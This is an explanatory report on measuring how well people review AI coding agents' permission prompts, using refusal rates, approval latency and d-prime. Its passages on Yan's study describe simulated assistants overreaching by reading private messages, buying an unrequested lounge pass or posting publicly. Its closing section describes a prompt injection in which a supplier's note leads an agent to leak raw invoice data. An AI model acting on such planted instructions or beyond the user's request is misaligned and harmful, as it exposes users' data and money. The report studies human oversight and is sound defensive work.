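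A user who never refuses may still be supervising the agent. Some users work in a container or other isolated environment with little to protect, and 82.2% of the survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in such a setting. Others let the agent act and step in afterwards. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Before concluding that someone who never refuses is approving actions without review, the team should check whether that person interrupts the agent or corrects its work. There is much more cause for concern if they do neither and work in a repository with real customer data.

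Refusals need sorting as well, because many only reflect the user's taste. Anthropic used Claude to classify why people interrupt Claude Code. The most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interruptions aren't refusals, but people probably have the same motives for both. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) sorts users' reactions into correcting the agent, rejecting its proposal, interrupting it and redirecting it. It counts a refused tool call as a rejection, whether the user feared a data leak or preferred another command. A team studying approval logs would have to split that category by whether the action would have done harm. The reason typed with the refusal, or the user's next message, will often make this clear.

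Sorting refusals by whether the refused action was harmful shows how much harm the reviewers stopped. The share of refusals that stopped a harmful action is like the positive predictive value of a medical test, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. In the example above, this share is 18 out of 297, or 6%, for the careful reviewer and 0.2% for the random reviewer. Even a reviewer who catches nearly every harmful action would therefore mostly be refusing harmless requests.

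Suppose a team reads its refusals and finds that 6% prevented harm. With a refusal rate of 3%, reviewers stopped a harmful action in 0.18% of all prompts. If 0.2% of prompts were for harmful actions, reviewers caught 90% of them, but if 2% were, they caught only 9%. Reading refusals gives the team a useful count of the harmful actions reviewers stopped, but not of those they approved.

Software that learns from past approvals can't tell these cases apart either. In a test of *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, and the system inferred a preference for fewer check-ins. It then skipped the plan checkpoint for low-risk plans but kept it for security-sensitive files. A real user who approved 95% of requests out of fatigue would also get fewer check-ins. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools shouldn't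 treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect habit or a deadline.

### How many prompts a run needs

Attentive reviewers also produce long runs of approvals, so a long run does not prove rubber-stamping. Someone who refuses a share *r* of prompts will approve *n* in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a 3% refusal rate, the probability is 54% for 20 consecutive prompts, 22% for 50, and about 5% for 100, so a run shorter than 100 is very weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

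The required run of approvals is longer if the reviewer refuses only harmful requests. The table shows how many approvals in a row each reviewer would still give 5% of the time.

| Reviewer | Refusals per 10,000 prompts | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 3% of all prompts | 300 | about 100 |
| Catches 90% of harmful requests, refuses no harmless ones, base rate 1% | 90 | about 330 |
| Catches 90% of harmful requests, refuses no harmless ones, base rate 0.2% | 18 | about 1,660 |

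Even the excellent reviewer in the last row would approve 1,000 prompts in a row about one time in six. If someone approves 300 prompts in a row, we can be 95% confident that their refusal rate is below about 1%, but we can't tell whether they missed anything. If 0.2% of requests are harmful, a run needs about 1,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful request.

Searching many users' logs for long runs of approvals creates false alarms. If 1,000 users each answered 100 prompts, with a 3% chance of refusing each one, about 48 users would show no refusals by chance. A single user with 1,000 prompts would probably have a run of 100 approvals. A team should therefore fix the window in advance, such as each person's most recent 300 prompts, instead of looking for the longest run.

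Small samples also make individual approval rates unreliable. Three refusals in 100 prompts are consistent with a true refusal rate from about 1% to 8.5%, which includes both of Anthropic's figures. With 30 refusals in 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 2.1% to 4.3%.

These calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. A developer who dislikes an approach may refuse five versions of it in ten minutes and then approve everything for a week. Hossain and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their analysis, because treating all 960 decisions as independent would have overstated its precision. A team can reduce this problem by counting repeated refusals of one approach as one, and by reporting the number of sessions alongside the number of prompts, since a thousand prompts from ten sessions are much weaker evidence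 about a reviewer than a thousand from two hundred.

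## Approvals given faster than the request can be read

Refusals are rare, so a team can learn only a limited amount from them. Some approvals are also informative because they are given too quickly for anyone to have read the request. To find these, the team needs the text the user saw in each prompt and the time they took to approve it.

For each prompt that a person approved, the team calculates how long the person took to answer after the prompt appeared and estimates the minimum time needed to read the text. It then reports the share of approvals that took less than that minimum.

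### The reading-time floor

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research, *How many words do we read per minute?*, put the average silent reading speed of adults at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. That is about a quarter of a second per word:

reading time in seconds = number of words × 60 / 238

At about 240 words per minute, a 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read. Someone who answers in 1.5 seconds has had time to read about six words, enough for the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`.

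A minimum reading time based on average speed is too strict, because many people read faster and regular users don't reread the answer options, which hardly change. A fairer minimum is based only on the words that differ from one prompt to the next and allows for a reader twice as fast as average. If 25 of the 60 words are the same every time, the minimum is based on the other 35.

| Words to read | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at twice that speed |
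|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 35 | 8.8 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 60 | 15.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |

Commands are harder to read than prose. A long file path counts as one word if the software splits text at spaces, but nobody reads it in a quarter of a second. A reading-time floor based on word count is therefore too low for many commands. Approvals faster than the floor are still too fast for full reading, but so are some slower ones.

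Approval latency should start when the user can see the prompt. In *Alice in Warningland*, a study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) started timing when the warning came to the foreground of a tab. An agent's prompt may likewise wait behind another window or in a queue, and counting that wait would overstate reading time. Latency can also understate reading time, because many agents describe what they are about to do, and a user who follows along may have read the command before the prompt appears.

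Some answers come too fast for the user to have seen the prompt. People need about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple visual signal, and longer to choose between answers. An approval within 0.3 seconds is probably a key press meant for something else, such as Enter pressed to send a chat message just as the prompt appears. A script that answers prompts automatically would look the same in the logs. The team should count these approvals separately, because asking people to read more carefully won't prevent them. The software could instead ignore key presses for the first half-second after a prompt appears.

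Suppose a log holds 1,000 approvals. Of these, 20 took less than 0.3 seconds, and another 430 took longer than that but less than the reading floor. The team would report that 2% came before the user could respond to the prompt and 43% came too fast for the user to read it in full, but it shouldn't report that 45% were careless.

### Fast approvals that are sound and slow ones that are empty

A developer who has approved `npm test` forty times needs only a second to recognise and approve it. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default describes developers making dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. Reading 200 prompts of 60 words each would take 50 minutes, so even a conscientious user will skim many of them.

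People can approve a prompt quickly because they recognise it, so the team can leave out prompts whose exact text the same person has approved before. Nearly identical prompts should stay in the count. A command to push to a public repository may differ by one word from yesterday's push to a private one, and a user who recognises its general shape could miss the change. Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues also said they sometimes skipped review when short of time, so the count will probably rise around deadlines.

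Short commands cause the opposite problem. At the average reading speed, the floor for `python3 setup.py` is half a second, so almost any approval takes longer, even though the user would have to open the script to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also notes that complex one-line commands can be hard to interpret.

Slow approvals are weaker evidence of review than they look, because the user may have been away from the screen. If someone answers nine prompts in one second each and the tenth in 71 seconds because of a phone call, the average is 8 seconds, even though they only glanced at each request. The team should therefore report the median and the share below the floor instead of the average. Delays can also reflect a backlog. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviews of agents' pull requests took longer to arrive while reviewers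 commented less.

### Whether the same person slows down

A better test compares how long the same person takes over different requests. Someone who is paying attention should take longer over a riskier or less familiar request, even if most of their answers are quick, while someone who approves by reflex will take about the same time over everything.

Two hypothetical users each approve 100 prompts, 90 routine and 10 deletions. Both take about 1.1 seconds on routine prompts, but User A also takes 1.1 seconds on deletions, while User B takes 6. Their overall median latency is the same, and most of User B's approvals may fall below the reading floor, as User A's do. However, the ratio of median deletion latency to median routine latency is more than 5 for User B and 1 for User A.

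Riskier commands are often longer, so the team should compare prompts of similar length or divide each latency by the number of words. It should also set the risk labels before the person answers, for the reasons given in the part on what to record. The team can check the effect of familiarity without risk labels by comparing how long a person took to answer the first and tenth times a command appeared.

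This comparison should exclude refusals, because typing a reason may add many seconds that have nothing to do with reading. If people refuse risky requests more often, including refusals would make them seem to review risky requests more carefully than they do.

Ten risky prompts can be enough for this comparison if the difference in latency is large. Latencies are skewed, so the team should work with their logarithms, which also turns ratios into differences. Suppose one person's log latencies have a standard deviation of 0.8, so that their answer times commonly vary by a factor of about two in either direction. The average of ten risky prompts then has a standard error of 0.8/√10, or 0.25. A doubling of latency is a difference of 0.69, nearly three standard errors, so ten risky prompts and a long record of routine ones would usually reveal it. A 20% increase is a difference of only 0.18,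 which is too small to detect reliably with ten prompts. Correlated answers would weaken the result, as they do for approval rates.

Users who don't slow down may have good reasons, such as working in a container with nothing valuable in it. A user who pauses for 6 seconds over a deletion may still approve it, so a longer pause is evidence that the user is paying attention, but not that the review prevents harm.

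### Separating rapid answers from considered ones

A team can also estimate a cut-off from the latencies. This method assumes that the log mixes rapid and considered answers, and that the times of each kind follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution suits response times, which can't be negative and have a long tail of slow answers.

Let *w* be the share of rapid answers, *R(t)* the distribution of rapid times and *C(t)* the distribution of considered times. The software fits the following curve to the data by finding the values of *w* and of the average and spread of each distribution that make the observed times most likely:

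density of latency *t* = *w* × *R(t)* + (1 − *w*) × *C(t)*

The probability that an answer given after *t* seconds was rapid is the rapid part of this sum divided by the whole:

*w* × *R(t)* / [*w* × *R(t)* + (1 − *w*) × *C(t)*]

For example, suppose 60% of answers are rapid, with a median of 1.2 seconds, and the considered answers have a median of 9 seconds. Suppose also that the standard deviations of the log times are 0.4 for rapid answers and 0.7 for considered ones. An answer after 2 seconds then has a 92% chance of being rapid, and an answer after 5 seconds has less than a 1% chance. An answer after about 2.8 seconds is equally likely to be rapid or considered. A cut-off there would misclassify about 2% of the rapid answers and 5% of the considered ones.

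Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used this method in *From Delegation to Action Approval* to remove rushed responses from their survey of developers who use coding agents, which paid US$6 for a valid response. They first considered a minimum of 12 minutes, half the median completion time in a pilot. They then noticed two groups in the completion times of the 379 remaining responses from social media and referrals. A mixture of two log-normal distributions fitted these times better than a single distribution, by 121 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the better model. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, and Wu and colleagues excluded the 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes.

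That is two thirds of the responses from those channels, so much depended on the model. Two other facts support the cut-off. It was close to the 12 minutes that Wu and colleagues had derived from the pilot, and every response from Prolific, a paid research panel, took longer than 12 minutes. In the final sample of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A log of approval prompts may therefore also contain a large group of rapid answers, although the 64% comes from developers' reports of their own habits, not measured times.

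A two-part mixture model of response times is less reliable for approval prompts than for a survey. Everyone in the survey answered the same questionnaire, and after Wu and colleagues removed duplicates, each person should have contributed one response time. Approval prompts range from two-word commands to long file edits, so the model could separate short prompts from long ones, and the team would mistake a difference in length for a difference in care. Pooling users can cause the same error if some people are quicker than others. Fitting the model to latency per word, and to each person separately where there is enough data, reduces both problems.

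A better fit with two log-normal distributions doesn't prove that there are two groups, because together they can imitate a single distribution with an unusual shape. With tens of thousands of prompts, the criterion will favour the more complicated model even if the data depart only slightly from the simpler one. Users who step away can also distort the fit, because answers that arrive after lunch may form their own group and pull the "considered" group upwards. Adding a third component or limiting the longest latency counted would help.

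The cut-off also depends on how common rapid answers are. If a team saves allow-rules for routine commands and the rapid share in the example falls from 60% to 30%, the equal-probability cut-off drops from 2.8 to about 2.4 seconds, even though people read requests the same way as before. To compare months, the team should keep one cut-off fixed and report how the share of answers below it changes.

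### What browser warnings recorded

Browsers provide detailed timing data on how people answer security prompts. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in mid-2013 to users who shared usage data. People clicked through 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. For SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity, the rate was 33.0% in a test version of Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt concluded that people do respond to some warnings, and that a warning's design probably has a large effect on whether they do.

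Akhawe and Felt recorded decision times only for Chrome's SSL warnings. According to the text of their paper, 47% of the people who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the page did so within 3.5 seconds. The counts printed with the paper's histogram support the second figure but not the first, because they show 35% of click-throughs within 1.5 seconds and 47.5% within 1.8. By those counts, the median was about 1.9 seconds for people who continued and 3.9 seconds for people who left, so people who continued did decide faster, as the paper reports.

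They interpret it to mean that people who click through often do so after less consideration. Another explanation is that people recognized the warning. Chrome did not remember earlier choices, so regular visitors to a site with a faulty certificate saw the same warning each time. Many of these warnings were also false alarms, since earlier research had found that misconfiguration triggered one on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites.

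In the histogram, about 1.9% of click-throughs took less than 0.4 seconds, but only 0.15% took between 0.4 and 0.56 seconds, after which the numbers climb to a peak at around 1.4 seconds. That gap suggests that the earliest answers were accidents or timing errors rather than very quick decisions, which supports a separate reaction-time floor. Above the gap, the times form one hump with a long tail, so there is no second gap where a team could place a cut-off between rapid and considered answers. A mixture model would have to infer that cut-off from the curve's shape.

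Akhawe and Felt also compared types of certificate error. The most common type, an issuer the browser didn't trust, accounted for 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of those. For expired certificates, the rate was 57.4%. About half of the recorded times were under 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers and under 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue, in which people give the least thought to the errors they see most often.

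Part of the difference arises because the histogram by error type must include people who left the page, since it contains about 14 million times and there were only 10.7 million click-throughs. People who left took about twice as long as those who clicked through, and they left more often when the certificate had expired. Expired certificates would therefore have seemed to receive more thought even if every click-through had taken the same time. Chrome's data also contained too few warnings per person to follow individuals, so the study can't show whether anyone slowed down for an unusual error.

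Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues later tried six versions of Chrome's SSL warning, measuring 130,754 displays, to see whether imagery, extra steps and style would lower the click-through rate. They did not test whether repetition reduces attention. Wu and colleagues cite research which found that repeated warnings receive less attention over time.

### Timings for agents and for insurance claims

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a distribution of approval latencies for agent prompts, so teams have no baseline for judging whether their own are unusual. Anthropic reports what paid testers approved in an experiment and how many prompts they had already answered, but not how long they took. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an average of 142 seconds over 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, for participants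 who approved every action individually.

The average response time puts an upper limit on the share of slow answers. If the average is *m* seconds, at most *m*/*t* of the answers can have taken *t* seconds or longer, because a larger share would push the average above *m*. In Yan's study, at most about half of the answers could have taken 15 seconds or longer. A very low average is therefore strong evidence that nobody reviewed most of the requests. Long pauses on a few requests can produce a high average by themselves, so a high average is poor evidence that people reviewed most of them.

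The best-known case of a very low average review time comes from health insurance. Using internal documents and interviews with former employees, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

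By the calculation above, no more than 4% of those refusals could have received 30 seconds of attention. Many states' laws and regulations require insurers' doctors to do this review, so the timing is more damaging than it would be for a familiar shell command. Because the machine proposed the refusals and a person agreed to them, a high refusal rate would not have indicated careful review.

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described the process as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. A later Cigna fact page says that 94% of the claims subject to this review are paid automatically, that the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the software only matches codes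 and does not use artificial intelligence. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court. Cigna also says that nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment.

These replies concern the purpose of the process and the claims it pays, and don't give a different time for the refusals. ProPublica says Cigna did not answer its detailed questions about the numbers. Quick signatures may have done little harm if the list of accepted procedures was accurate, but any protection against a wrong refusal came from the list and from appeals, not from the doctor who signed. One patient, a physician, appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after he took it, an outside reviewer found it justified. A company document estimated that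 only 5% of people would appeal.

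## Whether refusals follow the risk of the action

A reviewer can spend ten seconds on every request and still approve all of them. A team can check whether people act on what they read by comparing how often they refuse requests with different risks. Attentive reviewers should refuse deletions and uploads more often than test runs. If reviewers refuse risky and routine requests equally often, their refusals probably have little to do with safety.

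### Labelling requests before looking at the answers

Each request needs four risk labels, and the person or program assigning them must not know whether the user approved it.

| Label | Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can someone restore what the action changes? | Moving an email to the trash | Permanently deleting a record |
| Reach | Does the action affect anything outside the user's own environment? | Editing a local file | Sending a message or spending money |
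| Data sensitivity | Does the action use health, financial, location or login data, or private messages? | Reading a public web page | Reading bank transactions |
| Fit with the task | Does the user's request call for the action? | Booking a ride the user asked for | Buying a lounge pass nobody mentioned |

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, treats reversibility as one of the properties that determine how dangerous an action is. Yan classifies agents' tools by reach and data sensitivity.

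Fit with the task is the hardest label to assign, because the labeller has to read the user's instructions as well as the action. It is also important. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where a file's contents came from and compares each action with the user's restrictions. It detected 69 of 80 violations that emerged only over several steps. Without the user's restrictions, it detected only 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless actions.

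Two people should label a sample independently to show how often they agree. A language model can label the rest, but it may label too many requests as risky. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used models to sort tools into destructive and non-destructive, and two human annotators checked a sample. Of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about, they disagreed with the models on 5, all of which the models had called destructive and the annotators judged reversible or harmless. Such errors make reviewers look less discerning than they are. If people refuse 30% of risky requests and 2% of ordinary ones, but half the requests flagged as risky are ordinary, the refusal rate for flagged requests is only 16%.

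In this invented example, a team labels 2,000 prompts. Of these, 1,700 raise no concern and 300 raise at least one. Some prompts raise more than one, so they appear in several rows.

| Label | Prompts | Refused | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | 1,700 | 34 | 2.0% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Hard to reverse | 120 | 18 | 15.0% | 9.7% to 22.5% |
| Reaches outside | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 8.5% |
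| Sensitive data | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.7% to 8.7% |
| Does not fit the task | 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 14.2% to 40.2% |

These reviewers clearly refuse more often when an action is hard to undo or unrelated to the task. For sensitive data, the interval for the refusal rate includes 2.0%, the rate for requests that raise no concern, so there is no sign in the log that reviewers treat such data differently. The upper end of the interval makes it unlikely that they refuse as many as one in ten of these requests.

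As with approval rates, these intervals are too narrow if a few cautious developers made most of the refusals. To check, the team can draw a random sample of users from the log, allowing repeats, recalculate the refusal rate, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a more realistic interval.

The table shows whether people refuse riskier actions more often, but calculating the share of harmful actions they catch requires knowing which requests were harmful. Users ask for most deletions, so an informed reviewer would approve most of them. A 15% refusal rate for hard-to-reverse actions therefore doesn't mean that reviewers caught 15% of the harmful ones.

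### Measuring the gap between the two rates

When a team does know which requests were harmful, it can combine the catch rate and the false-refusal rate into one number. Psychologists call it d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 2.3% into about −2. A reviewer who refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of 0. In the two-by-two table example, Reviewer A has a d′ of about 3.3 and Reviewer B has a d′ of 0.

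The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Impressions vary randomly around an average, which is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The reviewer refuses when the impression passes a threshold, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reviewer who becomes stricter refuses more requests of both kinds, but d′ stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who work with AI decision support, because it measures their ability to tell good from bad separately from the amount of evidence they demand.

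The threshold can matter as much as the ability. The table shows three reviewers who all have a d′ of 1.8.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| 18% | 82% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 1% | 30% |

A reviewer who is reasonably good at recognising danger will still approve most dangerous actions if they almost never refuse any. A team should report both rates alongside d′.

In a small sample, a reviewer is more likely to refuse all or none of the requests of one kind, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing. With 7 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones, a perfect reviewer would then score about 3.3, so a test that short can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from a perfect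 one.

Pooling reviewers' decisions can also understate their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 2. The stricter one refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, while the more lenient one refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Their average refusal rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.3.

### What people refused in a simulated day

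Yan compared refusals of necessary and unnecessary actions among 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each received US$10 to supervise a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond it. Yan assigned these labels when writing the script, so nobody had to guess them afterwards.

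The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. If overreach counts as harmful, these are the catch rate and the false-refusal rate. Their z values are 0.24 and −1.56, so d′ is about 1.8. The 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.1 if all 612 decisions were independent, but the real interval is wider because each person made 18 of them.

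These people refused overreach ten times as often as required actions, so they weren't approving by reflex, but they still approved 40% of the overreach. The conditions made careful review easier: the session took only a few minutes, the descriptions were in plain language, and 39% of the requests were overreach. But none of their own money or data was at stake, which may have made them less careful.

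The average hides large differences between actions. The table's middle column covers people who approved every action individually. The right-hand column covers people who had written their own rules, and includes only the prompts that those rules sent back to them.

| Overreach action | Approved, no rules | Approved, own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
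| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The airport call shows that an action can overreach without being harmful. Nobody had asked for it, but 30 of 34 people were willing to allow it, and an informed, attentive user might well do the same. When the call is excluded, the block rate for overreach is 68% and d′ rises to about 2.0. A team that counts every unrequested action as harmful will similarly underestimate its reviewers.

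Approval rates for the other six actions don't follow reversibility closely. People were as willing to approve a permanent deletion as a $12 purchase. They were least willing to approve the public post, which reaches other people and is hard to take back. With only 34 people, a measured rate of 35% is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 52%, so the study could have missed moderate differences between these actions.

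Yan expected that people might do better if they decided in advance. A group of 35 set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). They blocked less overreach than the group without rules, who decided on each action individually. The difference was 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide most actions at a prompt. At those prompts, they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in the group with rules, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

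The study can't show why people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt already protected by the rules, but they also saw prompts only for the categories they had chosen to be asked about. Yan recruited extra participants for this group after random assignment ended, although the first 94 participants showed a similar 25-point gap. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take.

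Participants in all three of Yan's designs, including one with an automated check, reported a strong sense of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that 36 people who oversaw AI agents were about equally confident on every task, although how well they detected defects varied substantially. Asking reviewers whether they feel in control therefore can't replace checking what they refuse.

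### What developers say they check

No comparable experiment covers developers doing their own work, but surveys give some idea of how they think they behave. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. 58.9% said they would never allow access to email or other personal information. Yan's participants weren't developers, but 35% of those without rules let the assistant read private messages that nobody had asked it to open.

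Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Developers therefore report more care with sensitive files, but the range across the seven types is narrow.

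Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Approving an action differs from reviewing code because the developer has to predict what the action will do, usually in the middle of other work, instead of examining a finished product they can return to. Some effects of actions, such as a leaked file, also never appear in the code.

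Inspecting diffs was an exception. Developers who did this when reviewing code were less likely to approve, without close review, actions that read secrets, used personal or regulated data, changed production settings or ran destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It is also possible that the same people inspect diffs and read prompts because they are careful, in which case showing more diffs wouldn't make anyone else careful.

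Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to approve actions less carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually. The adjusted odds were 2.8 times as high, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.8. Perhaps people who know the risks rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. They may also be more honest about their habits. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show whether awareness or careless approval came first.

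All of these figures are self-reported, and people may forget how they answered routine prompts or describe the care they think they should take. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about allow-rules, so some developers may have been describing prompts for every command, and others only the prompts that remained after they had allowed safe commands in advance. Logs could settle some of these questions, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agent actions.

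### Risky actions that never reach a prompt

If users answered 30 prompts for deletions while allow-rules let 600 other deletions through, the refusal rate covers only about 5% of all deletions. The team should therefore show the number of automatic approvals next to each refusal rate. It should also label automatically approved actions the same way as prompted ones, to see whether allow-rules cover mainly harmless actions.

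Removing easy requests also changes the reviewers' scores. In another of Yan's designs, an automated check approved 8 of the 11 required actions and sent the other 3 to the user, along with all 7 overreach actions. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach and, judging from the published completion rate, refused about 15 of the 132 required actions they saw, or 11%. That gives a d′ of 1.3, compared with 1.8 for people who saw every request. A small part of the drop comes from blocking less overreach. The rest comes from refusing a larger share of the required actions, probably because the check had already approved the ones that nobody would question. Counting the check's approvals as the user's decisions would raise d′ to about 2.0, higher than for people who saw every request.

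A log may contain no refused deletions because the application doesn't require approval for deletions. Yao and colleagues studied 25 open-source applications that support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under default settings, 16 of them have no approval step for an ordinary tool call. When the 25 applications were paired with a sample of destructive tools, 60.7% of the combinations had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of actual use.

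### Labels that stop at the tool's name

Labelling each tool's risk once takes less work than labelling every call, but it misses the arguments, the details the agent supplies for a particular call. An email tool can send a message to a colleague or a stranger, and a shell tool can list a folder or erase it. If a team labels both calls alike, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous one will seem to refuse at random.

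Labels based on names and descriptions are also often wrong about the tool itself. Yao and colleagues first searched for destructive tools with fixed rules based on verbs, descriptions and similar clues. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found the rules had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Tool developers can mark a tool as destructive, but an estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither that mark nor any confirmation step of their own. Under the MCP specification, applications should not trust such marks unless they trust the server that supplies them.

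Yan's language-model classifier, which uses each tool's name, description and list of inputs, agreed with human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of 120 tools, compared with 78% for keyword matching. In a simulation where users had banned one type of action, it still let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. For 5 of 10 deliberately difficult tools, its action labels changed when it ran again. It doesn't receive the arguments of each call, so even a perfect version would treat the two emails alike.

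A workable compromise is to start with the tool's label, then use fixed rules to raise the risk rating when an argument contains an unknown recipient, a path outside the project or a large payment.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with risk

Developers often say no because they dislike an approach. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% said they stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found similarly varied reasons for the rejection of 353 code contributions by agents. About 36% showed signs of technical failure, 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had too little evidence to tell why.

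Refusals over matters such as style can hide a real response to risk. Suppose developers refuse 8% of 1,000 file edits, mostly over style. They also refuse 1% of 900 ordinary shell commands and 10% of 100 risky ones. Grouping the edits with the ordinary commands gives a refusal rate of 4.7% for low-risk requests, so people seem to refuse risky requests only about twice as often. Among shell commands alone, they refuse risky ones ten times as often as ordinary ones.

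The opposite error is also possible. Refusals may rise with risk even if reviewers don't consider safety, because large edits are riskier than small ones and also give reviewers more to dislike. Comparing requests of the same type and similar size reduces both errors.

### Risks the prompt does not show

A low d′ can also come from prompts that hide the danger. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats oversight as a signal detection task, distinguishes between whether the reviewer has access to signs of a problem and whether the reviewer notices them.

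The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much users' decisions depend on what they are shown. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look right, so only a user who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

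The experiment tested four prompts. The part on approval rates gave results for the first and last, and the table adds results for the other two and a d′ for each prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| The description and exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| The arguments, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
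| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |

With more information, volunteers refused more requests of both kinds, but d′ also rose, so they had not simply become stricter. The difference between the last two prompts is less certain. After adjustment, the interval for approvals of harmful requests ran from 19.7 points fewer with the rearranged facts to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. Volunteers took a median of 33 to 39 seconds to answer the better prompts, compared with 16 for the short description.

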